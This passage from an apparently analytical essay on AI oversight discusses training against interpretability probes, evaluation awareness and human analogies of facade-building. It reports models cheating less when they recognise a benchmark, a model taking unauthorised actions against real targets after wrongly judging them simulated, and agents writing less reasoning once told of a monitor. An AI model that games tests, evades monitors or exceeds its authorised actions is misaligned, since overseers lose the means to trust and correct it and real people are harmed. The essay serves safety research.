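The most serious reason to leave interpretability out of training is to keep it as a held-out check, and Nanda treats it as such. A commenter on his post explained why internal signals might deserve special protection. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the chain of thought that produced it and the activations behind that chain of thought, but after training on the activations, the developer has no earlier stage left to check.

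Nanda answers that interpretability has several tools, so if a simple probe fails, a more flexible probe or an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. He also doubts that there is much to protect so far, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust and regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety reports as experimental. He expects little harm from some uses, such as training a model to write tidier code, where nobody relies on the same signal to detect deception.

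He is more worried about developers who keep replacing the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. After training against one frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model. Training against a series of new probes pushes the model to become unreadable by any of them. A commenter objected that if the gamble was acceptable the first time, it should be acceptable the next time too. But the total risk grows with each round. If each round has a 10% chance of leaving the model unreadable, the chance over 20 rounds is 88%.

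Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. Training tools must use little enough compute to run constantly, while testing before release can be slower and more thorough. But Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which weakens this approach. Suppose a testing tool normally catches 90% of deceptive answers. If its misses are unrelated to the training tool's, it will also catch about 90% of the deceptive answers that the training tool missed. If the two tools mostly miss the same answers, it might catch only 10% of them.

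Part of the disagreement is about how companies will behave. The commenter who wanted to protect the activations predicted that developers would adopt any profitable method until somebody proved that it made models hide things, and called this an inverted burden of proof. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for hiding, but would also have to show that the method had failed at its purpose or had broken an important tool. He concludes that people should research these methods, but does not claim that companies are ready to use them on their leading models.

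### When conduct under test becomes a record

A developer who trusts no internal signal can still watch what the model does. But an overseer usually sees how a model behaves in a test and uses that to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Test behaviour is therefore also a record, and a model that recognises the test might improve that record without changing what it does the rest of the time. Volkswagen's cars did this with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, which required no understanding on the car's part.

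Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, AISI ran a test in which the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. Its suspicion was correct, and suspecting a test is not misconduct. The important questions are whether the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work and whether it behaves differently when it does.

Let t be the share of tests in which a model suspects a test, and u the share of real tasks in which it does. If it misbehaves at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't, then

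misconduct in real use − misconduct in tests = (t − u)(b − a).

The gap disappears if the model is equally suspicious everywhere, or if its suspicions don't affect its behavior. AISI's 96% figure estimates only t.

There is some early evidence about the effect on conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of attempts with it and 57% without. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

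If we borrow 7% and 34% as the values of a and b, and set t at 0.96, the result depends almost entirely on u. A model would cheat about 23 percentage points more often in real use than in tests if it suspected a test in 10% of real tasks, but less than two points more often if it suspected one in 90% of them.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the score. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated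 a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that there was a benchmark and that it measured behavior. A model that knows what its examiners want can give it to them, but it may do something else if it guesses wrong.

Interpretability can help here, since a model may treat a situation as a test without writing that it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its behavioral audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A developer could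 also lose this kind of evidence by training on the same readings.

A model can also be wrong when it says it is being tested. During a cybersecurity exercise run by AISI in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such conduct as evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

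Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. The improvement is a real change if training improved their conduct everywhere, but a facade if they only recognised the test. More tests that they can recognise won't show which explanation is right.

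### Human and machine cases compared

The four premises leave out some of the factors that determined the outcomes of the human cases. The table compares those cases with the experiments on AI models across five conditions.

| Condition | A facade is more likely if | Human cases | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old conduct still pay? | It pays better than the new conduct | Mexican farmers still needed to burn their fields. German foresters earned more from spruce. | An undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth. An honest puzzle solution could earn the full reward. |
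| What does a bypass cost? | It is cheap | Ambulance staff could alter a recorded time. Volkswagen had to write secret software. | It is cheap when gradients pass through the probe, and dearer when only new text can change the score. |
| Who controls the reader? | The people or system under inspection | English ambulance services reported their own times. Automatic monitors took over air readings in China. | The model writes its own chain of thought. The developer controls a probe, but training can change what it reads. |
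| Does the record bind? | The work can go on without it | A land title decides who owns a plot. A buyback plan forced no company to buy shares. | A concept bottleneck binds except where it leaks. A chain of thought binds in part, and a probe's reading doesn't bind at all. |
| Is there a held-out check? | There is none, or nobody uses it | Economists had hospital discharge records. Mexican officials ignored household studies of firewood. | Researchers have hidden tests and new probes, but a model may recognise a test. |

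The conditions can offset each other. English hospitals could easily fake shorter waiting lists, but they could also treat more patients, and most of the improvement seems to have been real.

A binding record changes the incentives, and if the system can do its work only through that record, an overseer who reads it is also reading part of the process. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives another example from AI, in which an automatic procedure improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights. Whatever the model has learned is then in the instructions, where a person can read it and delete the objectionable parts. This works only while the instructions stay in plain language that means the same thing to people and to the model.

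A held-out check doesn't prevent a facade if officials ignore the results, as they did in Mexico. An AI developer who finds a facade also has to be willing to delay the release or repeat the training.

### Where the analogy fails

German officials could reshape a forest without encouraging a facade, because trees don't respond to inspection. Developers have even more control over a model than foresters had over trees, since they can set every weight. But a trained model's behavior depends on what its training rewarded, and recent models also respond to signs that they are being watched. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the company told them about a monitor.

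Officials' interests and beliefs can lead them to maintain a facade or to undermine it. Mexican foresters protected false figures because they could have lost their jobs if the truth came out. But a Ugandan auditor exposed the theft of aid money, and the young recruits in Tilcsik's post-communist agency put its rules into practice because they believed in them. Gradient descent has no such interests or beliefs. The nearest equivalent to the recruits is the honesty a model has already learned, which the penalty on drift helps to preserve.

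Gradient descent has no motive, but that doesn't make it safer than an official. Principle or fear for their careers may have kept most Chicago teachers from altering even one test answer. Nothing similar restrains training, which will reinforce any small change that raises the reward. Training also samples far more variations than any group of officials could try, so a run of ten million attempts can produce by accident a trick that an official might never think of.

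On the other hand, gradient descent has no mechanism for preserving a facade that is no longer rewarded. The Mexican ministry's figures, by contrast, survived several changes of president because many people depended on them. Nobody can return Prussia's forests to 1780 and replant them without the tables, but a developer who finds a fault in the reward can correct it and train again from the same starting point, changing nothing else. OpenAI came close to this when it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant.
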